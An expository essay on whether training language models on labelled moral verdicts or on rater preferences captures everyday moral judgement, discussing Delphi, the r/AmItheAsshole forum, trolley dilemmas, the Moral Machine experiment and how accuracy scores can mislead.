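# Can preference optimisation capture everyday moral judgement? The limits of data-driven machine ethics

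## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

Machine ethics is the attempt to build computer systems whose outputs or actions take moral considerations into account. Early work in the field relied heavily on runaway-trolley dilemmas and imagined robots. Today people ask chatbots about their own lives, and many of their questions are small, such as "Is it all right to ignore my boss's phone call?" Developers can take two data-driven approaches to getting an AI system to answer. They can fit it to a large collection of people's moral verdicts on described situations, or train it to produce the answers people prefer. It is an open question whether either approach captures everyday moral judgement, which means noticing and weighing what matters morally in ordinary dealings with family, friends, colleagues and strangers.

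Even in a case as trivial-looking as the phone call, the right answer depends heavily on the circumstances. If you are free on a normal working afternoon, you should probably pick up. If you are in a meeting, you can let it ring, because the people in the room have a claim on your attention and you can call back in half an hour. If you are on holiday, your boss has a much weaker claim on you. But if the office is flooding and only you know where the stopcock is, neither the meeting nor the holiday is much of an excuse for not answering.

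Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) tried variations on this question in *Delphi*, using a language model of the same name that they had trained on people's moral judgements. For "Ignoring my boss's phone call" the output was "It's wrong". Adding a meeting or "outside of my working hours" changed it to "It's okay". The pattern reversed for a friend's call, which was rude to ignore outside your working hours but fine to ignore during them. The published examples about the boss's call don't include a holiday or an emergency, though ignoring an urgent call in general was labelled rude. Outputs like these are verdicts, short moral classifications of an act or a person. Jiang and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate what Delphi could do, so the list doesn't show how often it was wrong.

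In each of those examples, someone had already put the decisive fact in the input. A person asking about a real phone call may leave out the meeting or bury it among irrelevant details. Moral sensitivity is the separate ability to pick out the morally relevant facts when nobody has marked them, and a list of one-line situations hardly requires it.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

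A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, roughly a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, developers run the program over an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. At each point, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the model's probabilities reflect much of how people talk about bosses, phones and rudeness. After "I ignored my boss's call and", it will give some probability to an apology, a boast or a story about getting fired. The procedure does not favour considerate continuations over spiteful ones, as long as both appear in the text.

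Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training that adjusts the pretrained parameters using data developers have chosen for a purpose. Delphi is a simple example. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues started with an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's pretrained model T5 that had already had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025).

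Those judgements form a labelled moral dataset, a collection of described situations, each paired with verdicts from people called annotators. One entry might pair "ignoring my boss's phone call if I'm in a meeting" with "it's okay". Training on that entry makes the model more likely to give that verdict for that situation. Researchers hope that, after enough entries, the model will also give suitable verdicts for situations no annotator has seen.

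Comparisons between answers are a different kind of data. A rater reads a question and two answers from a model, then says which answer is better. Suppose the answers to the question about the boss are "Sure, let it ring, and text him afterwards that you were in a meeting" and "This depends on your employer's communication policy", and the rater picks the first. Preference optimisation means training a model to produce the outputs that raters, or a model used in their place, rank above the alternatives. The substitute is often a reward model, which developers fit to many such comparisons so that it gives any answer a single score.

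Both kinds of data record somebody's opinion, but the annotator judges the act of ignoring the call, while the rater judges a piece of writing about that act. The rater may have picked the first answer because it was morally sounder, because it was friendlier, or because she dislikes her own boss, and the recorded choice would be the same in each case. A comparison is also only relative, so one answer wins even if both give terrible advice. A verdict leaves out the annotator's reasons too, but it does commit the annotator to a view about the act.

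### The forum behind much of the data

Many of the verdicts that researchers use come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started it in 2013 after an argument with female colleagues about the temperature of their office. In *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, from the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, he explains that he wanted a judgement from somebody outside his social circle. Users still describe a real conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and strangers reply with a verdict and their reasons. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) lists five possible verdicts. The table below adds an invented case for each, in which someone on holiday did not answer a call from their boss.

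| Verdict | Stands for | A story that might earn it |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | You had promised to stay reachable, and a colleague lost her weekend covering for you |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | Your boss was calling about a form that could wait a fortnight |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | Your boss had forgotten you were away and called once |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Your boss called eleven times, and you told him later that a thief had taken your phone |
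| INFO | More information required | You never say whether you had agreed to be on call |

The forum's verdicts are lopsided, which affects what a model can learn from them. Between November 2022 and April 2023, about 72% were NTA, so a model that answered NTA to every post would have agreed with the forum about that often. INFO, the only verdict readers can use to ask for a missing fact, made up about 2%.

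It is also unclear whose opinion the final label expresses. WHYY reports that the comment with the most votes decides the outcome, which would make the label the view of one popular commenter. Other sources say a bot tallies the comments after 18 hours, which is closer to a poll.

The 250 posts Shaw and colleagues used averaged 2,158 characters, compared with 57 for the situations they took from Delphi's training data. Fifty-seven characters is about enough for "ignoring my boss's phone call if I'm in a meeting". A forum post has room for the history with the boss, what each side had promised and who was harmed by the missed call, but the account comes from only one party to the quarrel. The verdicts also concern blame for something that has already happened, whereas someone deciding whether to answer the phone wants to know what to do.

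### Rules first or examples first

The hope that machines could learn ethics from examples is older than language models. In the 2000s Wendell Wallach, who worked on bioethics at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen divided the ways of building a moral machine into top-down and bottom-up approaches, terms the field still uses.

A top-down approach starts from rules, standards or theories. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) gives the Ten Commandments, the utilitarian maxim and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as candidates. A designer writes the chosen theory into the software, which uses it to rank the available options. For the phone call, the designer might begin with "answer your employer during working hours". She would soon need an exception for meetings, then an exception to that exception for emergencies, and then a definition of an emergency. In *Why Machine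 Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit identified deeper problems: the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or no action at all, and no computer could add up all the consequences of an act, because they continue more or less without end.

In a bottom-up approach, as Wallach describes it, programmers don't write the rules. The system tries out courses of action, receives a reward for praiseworthy behaviour, and learns from that. Wallach had evolution and child development in mind, and he thought the learning algorithms of 2009 fell well short of what very young children can do. Allen and colleagues questioned why upbringing should be a reliable way to produce moral machines when it is not a very reliable way to produce moral human beings.

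Learning algorithms have improved enormously since then, and "bottom-up" now mostly means learning from datasets. Zhong, Song and colleagues use the word this way in their survey of the field, *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025). The Delphi researchers chose this approach for two reasons (Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Abstract rules are hard to apply when they conflict, as when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings. A large set of other people's judgements also leaves less room for the researchers' own moral views. They concede that some room remains and that a model trained this way can pick up the crowd's prejudices, so they would like to see top-down constraints added.

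Preference optimisation also appears to be bottom-up. Nobody writes down when it is all right to ignore a call, and the training resembles Wallach's picture of reward quite closely, except that it rewards the answers people choose, which may not be the praiseworthy ones. But developers usually give their raters written instructions, which introduce rules. Zhong and colleagues admit that the line between bottom-up and hybrid approaches depends partly on who draws it.

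In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) use "machine ethics" for systems with explicit moral reasoning and put learning from human feedback under "value alignment", though they allow that the boundary is not always sharp. The broader definition of machine ethics covers both, because it requires only that a system's outputs or actions take moral considerations into account.

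### Three targets

The choice between starting from rules and starting from examples leaves open what the method should achieve. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) noted in *Artificial morality* that different strategies call for different criteria of success. With today's systems, people often confuse three aims: predicting what people would say, producing answers that people like, and judging well.

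Delphi's builders wanted it to predict moral judgements, so it succeeds when its verdicts match those of the annotators. This aim belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of how people judge, as opposed to normative ethics, which asks how they ought to judge. Jiang and colleagues publish their collection as a record of what particular participants judged, without necessarily endorsing those judgements. The participants were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, so "what people would say" here means what members of this group would say. A system can predict their verdicts accurately even if those verdicts are wrong, just as a pollster can call an election correctly without thinking that the right candidate won.

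Preference optimisation aims directly to produce answers that people like, and it succeeds when raters pick the system's answer over another. This aim is sensible for many uses, because an answer that the reader finds clear and useful has some merit.

Judging well is harder to define. Baum and Slavkovik divide moral judgement into sub-questions: which features of the situation are morally relevant, how they count for or against each option, and which options are therefore permissible, obligatory or forbidden. In the phone call example, the meeting and the flood are relevant and the ringtone isn't. The flood outweighs the meeting, so you ought to answer. Sometimes it is sensible to ask for more detail first, and Jiang and colleagues (2021) counted clarifying questions as part of judging. There is no agreed set of right answers to check judgements against, because people disagree about morality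 and no moral theory is generally accepted. Even a system that reaches the right answer shows moral competence, rather than mere moral performance, only if it does so because of the considerations that make the answer right.

Success at one of these aims does not show success at another. Suppose a hospital technician tells a chatbot on a Saturday that he is exhausted and his boss keeps calling, and asks whether he can ignore the calls. Halfway through his message, he mentions that he is on the emergency rota this weekend. Annotators who saw only "ignoring my boss's phone call outside of my working hours" would probably say that it's okay, and a system that predicted this would be marked correct. The technician would probably like to be told that he has earned his rest, and a rater who skimmed his message might like that answer too. A good judge would notice the rota and tell him to call back.

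Good judgement can also differ from majority opinion when the majority shares a prejudice. Allen and colleagues discuss a moral version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell its actions from a human being's, and they mention the worry that this standard is too low. They were equally wary of the opposite mistake of designing machine ethics as if human psychology were irrelevant.

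In easy cases the three aims usually lead to the same answer. If you are in a meeting and ignore a call that can wait, "it's okay" is what most people would say, what you would like to hear, and very likely correct. A test made up only of such cases therefore can't distinguish between a system that predicts what most people would say, one that tells users what they would like to hear, and one that judges well.

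## How everyday moral life differs from hard dilemmas

If easy cases can't separate a good judge from a good guesser, it seems natural to try harder ones. In moral psychology, and in the machine ethics that borrowed from it, these have usually been dilemmas: constructed cases with a few fixed options, each involving some harm or loss, in which the author has already stated the facts that matter. The runaway trolley is the standard example. *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who in 1967 imagined the driver of a runaway tram choosing between a track with five men working on it and a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander with a switch. In her other well-known version, the only way to save the five is to push a fat man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

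Hard dilemmas are difficult because every option is terrible. A moral question can also be difficult because you don't know what your options are, or haven't noticed that there is a question. Suppose your sister texts on Thursday to ask whether you could look after her children on Saturday. You are tired and would rather not. No lives are at stake, but it still isn't obvious what you should do.

### The trolley and the text message

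| Feature | Bystander at the switch | Your sister's text |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the options | The author, who allows two | You do: yes, no, only the morning, Sunday instead, or help finding a sitter |
| Whether the relevant facts are marked | Almost every stated fact matters | Mostly not. She writes "no worries if not", but she never normally asks at such short notice |
| Relationships | Strangers without names | A sister and her children, who have claims on you that strangers don't |
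| History | None | She looked after you when you had flu, and you have said no to her twice since |
| Repeated dealings | One choice, and the story stops | She will ask again, and so will you |
| Stakes | Certain death for one or five people | A lost Saturday, some resentment, perhaps something she hasn't mentioned |
| Asking and waiting | Impossible | You can ring her, and you can answer tomorrow |
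| Apology and repair | Nothing brings back the dead | You can say sorry and take the children next weekend |

People don't readily accept the restrictions of the trolley case. When Bauman and colleagues taught trolley problems, students doubted that a man's body could stop a train. They asked whether the workers really had nowhere to go, whether they themselves knew anyone on the tracks, and whether somebody at the railway could help. Those questions spoil a seminar exercise, but when your sister texts you, asking questions is a large part of being considerate. If you ring her and learn that she has a job interview, the problem changes before you have answered it. The best first reply to her text may be a question, which a format that accepts only yes or no can't record.

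The features also depend on one another. A refusal is a small matter partly because you can make up for it next weekend, and it matters more if it is the third in a row. Someone who saw only Thursday's text couldn't tell which kind of refusal they were judging.

These differences are a matter of degree. Ordinary life includes grave decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to move a confused parent out of her home, and some constructed dilemmas involve relationships. In the Heinz dilemma, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made the standard case in his field for almost two decades, a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife.

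### Noticing comes before choosing

In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), the philosopher Lawrence Blum gave an example of how much can happen before anyone makes a choice. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train with no free seats. One of the standing passengers is a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her, but Joan also notices that she is uncomfortable.

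Only Joan is in a position to decide whether to offer her seat. John hasn't noticed the woman's discomfort, so he never weighed her comfort against his own. He may hold the same principles as Joan about giving up seats, and might get up at once if a friend nudged him and said "she looks worn out". Blum supposes that John often misses this sort of thing, and counts it as a defect of character, though not a very serious one.

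A test question based on this scene might read, "A woman with two heavy bags is standing on a train and looks uncomfortable. Should you offer her your seat?" John would answer correctly, just as Joan would, because whoever wrote the question has already noticed the woman's discomfort for him. A computer system that answers correctly has shown no more moral sensitivity than John has. Trolley cases leave even less to notice, because nearly every fact in them is morally relevant.

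A trolley case consists only of a choice, but dealing with your sister's text also involves noticing that the request is unusual, wondering why, thinking of what you could offer, and perhaps asking her before you choose, then living with the result.

### What people report from their own days

For a long time, psychologists studied morality mainly through questionnaires and invented stories. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) instead used experience sampling, which asks people repeatedly about their recent experiences so that they don't have to reconstruct their lives from memory. They recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled each of them on a smartphone five times a day for three days, at random moments between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had done something moral or immoral,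 been the target of such an act, witnessed one or heard about one. If so, they described the event in their own words; if not, they could answer "none of the above".

Participants sent in 13,240 reports, and 28.9% of these included a moral or immoral event, in almost equal numbers. If the sampled hours were typical, people encountered such events in three or four hours of a twelve-hour day, including events they only heard about. When Hofmann and colleagues sorted the descriptions, about half (50.6%) concerned care or harm, 13.9% fairness and 12.8% honesty. The rest concerned authority, sanctity, loyalty, self-discipline or liberty, none of which made up more than 6%.

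What people did was also related to events earlier in the day. Participants who had benefited from someone's good deed were more likely than average to do one themselves later. Those who had already done a good deed were less likely than average to do another and more likely to do something immoral. These are associations in self-reports, so they don't establish that one event caused the next, but a study of one-off dilemmas couldn't have detected them.

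Self-reports are biased in favour of the people who make them. *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014) found that participants were about three times as likely to report a moral act of their own as an immoral one, but more than twice as likely to hear about other people's immoral acts as about their moral ones. The method can also record only what people noticed. On Blum's train, Joan might have reported an event, while John would have ticked "none of the above". The figure of 28.9% therefore excludes an unknown number of events that participants failed to notice.

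A much larger collection of ordinary cases comes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts from 2018 to 2021, with about 11 million comments. They wanted to draw their categories from the posts rather than from an existing theory, so three of them began by reading about 400 posts. The team eventually settled on 29 types of dilemma, and a post could belong to several. Online participants labelled 5,090 posts by type, and the researchers trained a language model on those labels to classify the rest.

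The most common type, in 44.2% of posts, was doing something the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Overreacting to someone's behaviour appeared in 35.7% of posts. Failing to do what the other person wants or expects, which would include turning down your sister, appeared in 24.0%, unintended harm in 22.9% and rudeness in 21.2%. In 12.7%, people wondered whether it was wrong even to feel a certain way. In typical posts, people asked about skipping a queue, splitting the rent, and whether you have to hang up other people's clothes when you take them out of the washing machine.

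More than 80% of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, which a dilemma about five unnamed workers has to leave out. The relationship affected what kind of question came up. Posts about mothers more often concerned failing to do what was expected, while posts about boyfriends more often concerned expecting something that the boyfriend hadn't done. Rudeness and fair procedure came up more between people who weren't close.

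Readers' verdicts varied by type as well. Yudkin and colleagues weighted each comment by its upvotes and found that, in posts whose authors had done the thing in question, an average of 31% of the weighted verdicts went against the author. Failing to do what somebody wanted drew the least condemnation (23.6%), so people may worry more than they need to about saying no. Cheating (45.3%) and deliberate dishonesty (43.2%) drew the most, ahead of intentional harm (39.2%). Yudkin and colleagues point out that users post when they are uncertain, so the worst harms probably never reach the forum. The ranking therefore doesn't show that people generally think lying is worse than hurting someone.

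Reddit's users are fairly young, and a forum with that name presumably attracts a certain kind of story. To check how far this mattered, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, a sample matched to the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The frequency of each type of dilemma in this sample correlated strongly with its frequency on the forum (0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). For judgements of how wrong each type was, the correlation was 0.68. Unintended harm was the most common type in the new sample, but other questions about relationships still took the next three places. This is decent evidence that the forum's mix of problems isn't peculiar to Reddit, at least within the United States. But people tell such stories only if they suspect they did something wrong, so John would be missing from both samples.

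### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of preferences over hard dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill. Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched it in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports about 2.3 million volunteers.

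Each visitor saw two pictures of the possible outcomes of an accident and clicked on the one they preferred. In a published example, a car whose brakes have failed can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Each session had thirteen accidents. A program assembled the scenes from twenty kinds of character, including doctors, athletes, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats, and put between one and five in each group. One scene per session was entirely random, and the program drew the others from about 26 million possible dilemmas.

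Awad and colleagues estimated the influence of nine factors. Six concerned the characters: their species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether sparing them required the car to swerve. For each factor, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect. For age, this is

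effect of youth = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old),

where P is a probability averaged over everything else in the scenes. The result was 0.49. When the choice is between a young group and an old one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a gap of 0.49 means that people spared the young about three times in four. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

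The program shuffled the other features at random, so the effect of age can't come from, for example, young characters being passengers more often. But that effect is an average across countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a largely Latin American cluster.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes left out a good deal. It was always certain who was a child and who would die, and none of the characters was the respondent's spouse or neighbour. The respondents chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample. Respondents who thought that age and status should count for nothing couldn't say so directly. The closest they could come was to follow a rule that ignored both, such as always letting the car drive on. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*,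 ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the trolley-type set-up had produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally.

A model fitted to 40 million such choices could probably predict quite well which group people would spare in the next scene. But it would learn almost nothing about your sister's Saturday, because nobody has listed the factors that matter there.

### What the hard cases are good for

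Philosophers kept their cases bare so that they could isolate what makes a moral difference. Foot compared her tram driver with someone who kills an unwilling donor to give his organs to five patients. In both cases one person dies and five live, yet most people accept the first and recoil from the second, so the number of deaths can't be all that matters. Foot used the contrast to argue for a distinction between avoiding injury and bringing aid. If she had given one of the victims a sister and a past relationship with the driver, it would have been much harder to tell what made the difference. The Moral Machine isolates features in a similar way, by randomising its scenes.

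Bauman and colleagues don't dispute this use in philosophy, but they are concerned about external validity, which is how well a study's results carry over to other situations. By their count, at least 136 behavioural science publications discussed trolley problems between 2000 and 2012, and 65 of these reported new studies. Many tests of AI systems have since used artificial dilemmas too. One worry is that people don't take the cases seriously. Of the undergraduates Bauman and colleagues surveyed, 63% said they laughed at least a little at the footbridge version and 33% at the switch version. Participants also rated trolley problems as much less realistic than short scenarios about abortion or gay marriage.

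An unrealistic experiment can still be informative if it triggers the same mental processes as real life. Bauman and colleagues compare this to studying fruit flies, which can teach us a lot about human genes but little about human bones. They therefore tested whether trolley cases produce a common reaction to moral disagreement, which is discomfort around people who reject one's strongly held moral views. Most participants found the cases unrealistic, and stronger conviction went with greater discomfort only among the minority who found them realistic. The result covers just one reaction, but it suggests that the problem is the far-fetched setting rather than the need to trade one harm against another. Bauman and colleagues would keep the trade-offs but study them where people really face them, such as in layoffs, product safety and the allocation of scarce medical resources.

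Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what people do. Students at Ghent University first rated ten such dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came one at a time into a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. Each was told that the five would receive a painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of this choice. The share of them who said they wouldn't press the button was twice the share who didn't press it in the laboratory. The ratings of the ten dilemmas didn't predict who would press the button, though they predicted some of what people felt and thought about the decision.

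The experiment used mice rather than people, but the researchers replied that the moral conflict has the same structure and that students' empathy for animals made no difference to the pattern of results, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*. The comparison is also limited because the ten ratings recorded how appropriate the students thought an action was, while the button recorded what they did, and people often fail to do what they think is right. Bialek (2019) adds that moral intuitions are worth studying even when they don't match behaviour. Few of us will ever face a choice like the trolley driver's, but we constantly judge other people who make momentous decisions. A chatbot is in much the same position when it judges a stranger's conduct.

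*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* qualifies this result with a later experiment on human targets, in which 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and directing it to a third person instead. This time the shocks were real, and answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted behaviour moderately well. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". So hypothetical answers give some information about behaviour, but not enough to substitute for observing it.

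Each participant then faced the same choice again, and about a third changed their decision, mainly to share the pain more fairly. The numbers were still two against one, but somebody in the room had already been hurt, so even this very bare dilemma now had a history. Some participants gave reasons that a count of victims would miss, such as that two people who suffer together at least have each other.

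In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that ethicists studying self-driving cars should pay more attention to mundane driving, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. Slowing down makes the crossing safer but everyone's journey longer, so somebody has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. The stakes on any one approach are usually small, but a fleet may follow the same policy on millions of approaches, so a slight difference in caution can mean many injuries.

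In reply to the objection that life-and-death dilemmas are rare, Awad and colleagues argue that we still need to agree in advance on how to resolve them. This is fair, because a manufacturer can't leave the software without a response to an unavoidable crash, and a bad response could kill people even if the car needs it only once. Awad and colleagues also recognise that cars will more often have to distribute risk among people when nobody is certain to be harmed. The Moral Machine's estimates are not much help with that. An engineer who knows that people would spare the young three times in four still doesn't know how fast a car should approach a crossing where a parked van hides the kerb and there may be a person of any age, or nobody, behind it.

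## Learning moral verdicts from labelled examples

The Moral Machine gathered millions of choices about one kind of emergency. A system that people can ask everyday questions about their bosses or sisters needs verdicts on a far wider range of situations. To build one, researchers collect descriptions of situations, get people's verdicts on them, turn both into questions and answers, fine-tune a language model on these, and test it on items left out of the training data.

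Delphi, the model behind the phone-call examples, is a good case to follow through these steps because its builders published so much about it. Jiang and colleagues built its training collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from verdicts that crowdworkers had already given for other datasets.

### Four sets of verdicts

ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories supplied almost all of the Norm Bank. Scruples, a fourth dataset, played only a small part in Delphi but treated disagreement differently.

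| Dataset | What it contains | Who gave the verdicts | What happens to ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Scenarios labelled ethical or unethical, with separate parts for common-sense morality, justice, duty-based ethics, virtue and utilitarianism | Crowdworkers, for part of the data | The makers looked for clear-cut cases |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rules of thumb about everyday situations, each with an action and a judgement of it | Crowdworkers | A middle label covers acts that are up to the individual |
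| Moral Stories | Seven-sentence stories that include a moral and an immoral action | Crowdworkers, who also wrote the stories | They hardly arise, because the writer decides which action is which |
| Scruples | 32,000 real-life anecdotes, and pairs of actions from which people picked the less ethical | Forum readers for the anecdotes, crowdworkers for the pairs | The data keep the split among the people who judged |

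A typical rule of thumb from Social Chemistry is "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", where "protecting the feelings of others" is the action and "it is kind" is the verdict. In Moral Stories, the same person invents the situation and decides which of the two actions is immoral, so the item is never ambiguous to its author and seldom to anyone else. Clear cases make labels more reliable, but a dataset built this way is unlikely to include ambiguous ones, such as a text from your sister that might or might not be a routine request.

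The four datasets also overlap. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) trace all or much of the text behind Scruples, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories to the forum r/AmItheAsshole. Moral Stories builds directly on Social Chemistry, and ETHICS contains some Reddit material. For Delphi, though, the verdicts came from crowdworkers, not the forum's readers.

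Social Chemistry supplies about 1.5 million of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million items, compared with 144,000 from Moral Stories and 21,000 from ETHICS. Another 28,000 come from Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts that crowdworkers had labelled for offensiveness. Jiang and colleagues included it to counter racism and sexism. They used only the pairs of actions from Scruples, for a separate mode in which Delphi compares two acts. They left out the Scruples anecdotes and the longer ETHICS scenarios, so Delphi learned mostly from short descriptions.

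### One opinion, several training items

Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn each verdict into several questions and answers. If a crowdworker read about someone who had missed the last bus and wrote the rule "It's rude to borrow your flatmate's bike without asking", the Norm Bank could contain all the following items.

| Form | What the model receives | The answer it should learn |
|---|---|---|
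| Action | Borrowing my flatmate's bike without asking | Negative, "it's rude" |
| Question | Can I borrow my flatmate's bike without asking? | Negative, "it's rude" |
| Action in its situation | Borrowing my flatmate's bike without asking, when I've missed the last bus | Negative, "it's rude" |
| Statement | It's rude to borrow your flatmate's bike without asking | Yes, "it's rude" |
| Reversed statement | It's kind to borrow your flatmate's bike without asking | No, "it's rude" |

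Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on about 1.7 million items, of which about 478,000 are statements to accept or reject and about 1.2 million are actions or questions to judge. They also varied the punctuation, capital letters and word forms to prepare Delphi for untidy typing, so the items represent fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions. If, for example, the verdict on an action is the same with and without a missed bus, the items contain no information about whether missing the bus is an excuse.

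The training itself ran through the data four times and took about three days on Google's specialised chips. In the standard procedure, which Talat and colleagues assume here, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(j | s)

Here s is a situation, j is the judgement recorded for it, and p(j | s) is the probability the model assigns to that judgement. The sum runs over all the training items. Suppose the bike question appears ten times, and seven annotators answered "rude" and three "okay". If p is the model's probability for "rude", the loss on these items is −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the annotators' proportions. As Talat and colleagues point out, even a model that matched them perfectly could only mimic the people who supplied the data, at the time they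 supplied it.

### Delphi and the GPT models

Delphi matched people's judgements on 92.8% of unseen items from the Norm Bank. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% when the prompt contained only the question and 82.8% when it also contained solved examples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't enable a model to fully predict people's moral judgements, even with further training to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. They think developers need to teach morality explicitly. The results fit this conclusion, but the comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on more than a million items in the same format and from the same sources as the test. GPT-3 gained 22.6 points from at most 30 examples in its prompt, and then beat GPT-4. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, and 30 of them can hardly have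 taught GPT-3 much about ethics. More likely, they showed it what sort of answer the test required.

The comparison includes no model newer than GPT-4, which is several generations older than the models in use in 2026, so the 79.5% figure does not indicate what a current model would score.

Comparing Delphi with the models it was built from is a fairer test of what it learned from the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi and those models 100 further examples for each of the five parts of ETHICS. Delphi then did better on all five, by 2.5% to 100.9% in relative terms. So training on everyday verdicts also helped with other moral tasks, though in some cases the benefit was tiny.

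Delphi was right 86.9% of the time when trained on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 items. The full training set raised this to 93.2%, which roughly halved the errors. Still, the pretrained model must already have contained most of what the test required, and a large share of the test items must have been easy.

The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues compared a training set of bare actions, such as "speaking", with a mixed set that included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixed set was one-seventh the size but produced the more accurate model (89.7% against 87.1%). This is encouraging for teaching everyday judgement from examples, because it suggests that a modest number of cases with some context can be more useful than a much larger number without.

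### When the circumstances pile up

Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations with contexts of varying complexity. For example, Delphi labelled "killing a bear" wrong, killing it to save a child okay, and killing it to please a child wrong. Delphi was 16.1% more accurate than GPT-3 on these situations. The researchers then looked at how the verdict shifted when they added context to a simple scenario. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as the human participants' verdicts, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the shift also had to match.

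Delphi's published outputs show why a moral verdict should reflect how serious a wrong is. Delphi labelled speaking loudly in a library "rude", and doing so because the library is on fire "okay". It also labelled speaking loudly because you have lied to people that the library is on fire "rude". This last verdict correctly treats the lie as removing the excuse, but it gives a false alarm, which can start a stampede, the same label as ordinary loud talking.

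Each item states the decisive circumstance outright, as with the phone call. Later robustness tests measured whether models can find such a circumstance in a long story and ignore irrelevant details.

### What an accuracy of 92.8% means

Jiang and colleagues describe the 92.8% in the main text as the share of predictions that match the annotators' labels, but in the caption to the results as the outcome of a human evaluation of 1,000 test items. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided. This is a more lenient standard than matching a label, since "rude" and "okay" might both be plausible answers to the question about the bike. The leniency probably made little difference overall, because the 93.2% from the experiment on training-set size seems to come from an automatic comparison with the labels.

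The weakness of automatic scoring is that it ignores most differences of degree. Verdicts in the data are positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual). Jiang and colleagues often found it hard to tell positive from discretionary, so they merged the two for their two-way accuracy score. For answers in words, they sorted about 1,000 phrases into positive and negative and checked only whether Delphi's phrase was on the same side as the annotator's. By this measure "it's rude" and "it's wrong" are the same answer, so the verdict on the false fire alarm would count as correct. "It's okay" and "it's good" are also treated as the same. You are permitted either to turn down your sister's request or to give up your Saturday for her children, but only the second is generous, and a model could miss this distinction every time without lowering its score.

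Accuracy also favours the commonest verdict. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators call an act rude and 40 call it okay, and the test label comes from one of them at random. A model that always answers "rude" will be right 60% of the time. A model that answers "rude" six times in ten and "okay" four times in ten, as the annotators do, will be right less often:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the test label is the majority's verdict, the first model scores 100% and the second 60%. In either case, a model gets the best score by never expressing the minority's view.

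This hardly matters for easy items, where almost everyone agrees. Most of the Norm Bank's items are probably easy, judging by the score. No model can reliably predict when one annotator will disagree with the rest, so when each label comes from a single person, an accuracy above 90% is possible only if people seldom disagree. The figure is good evidence that Delphi can predict verdicts on short, mostly uncontroversial descriptions, but much weaker evidence about cases people find difficult.

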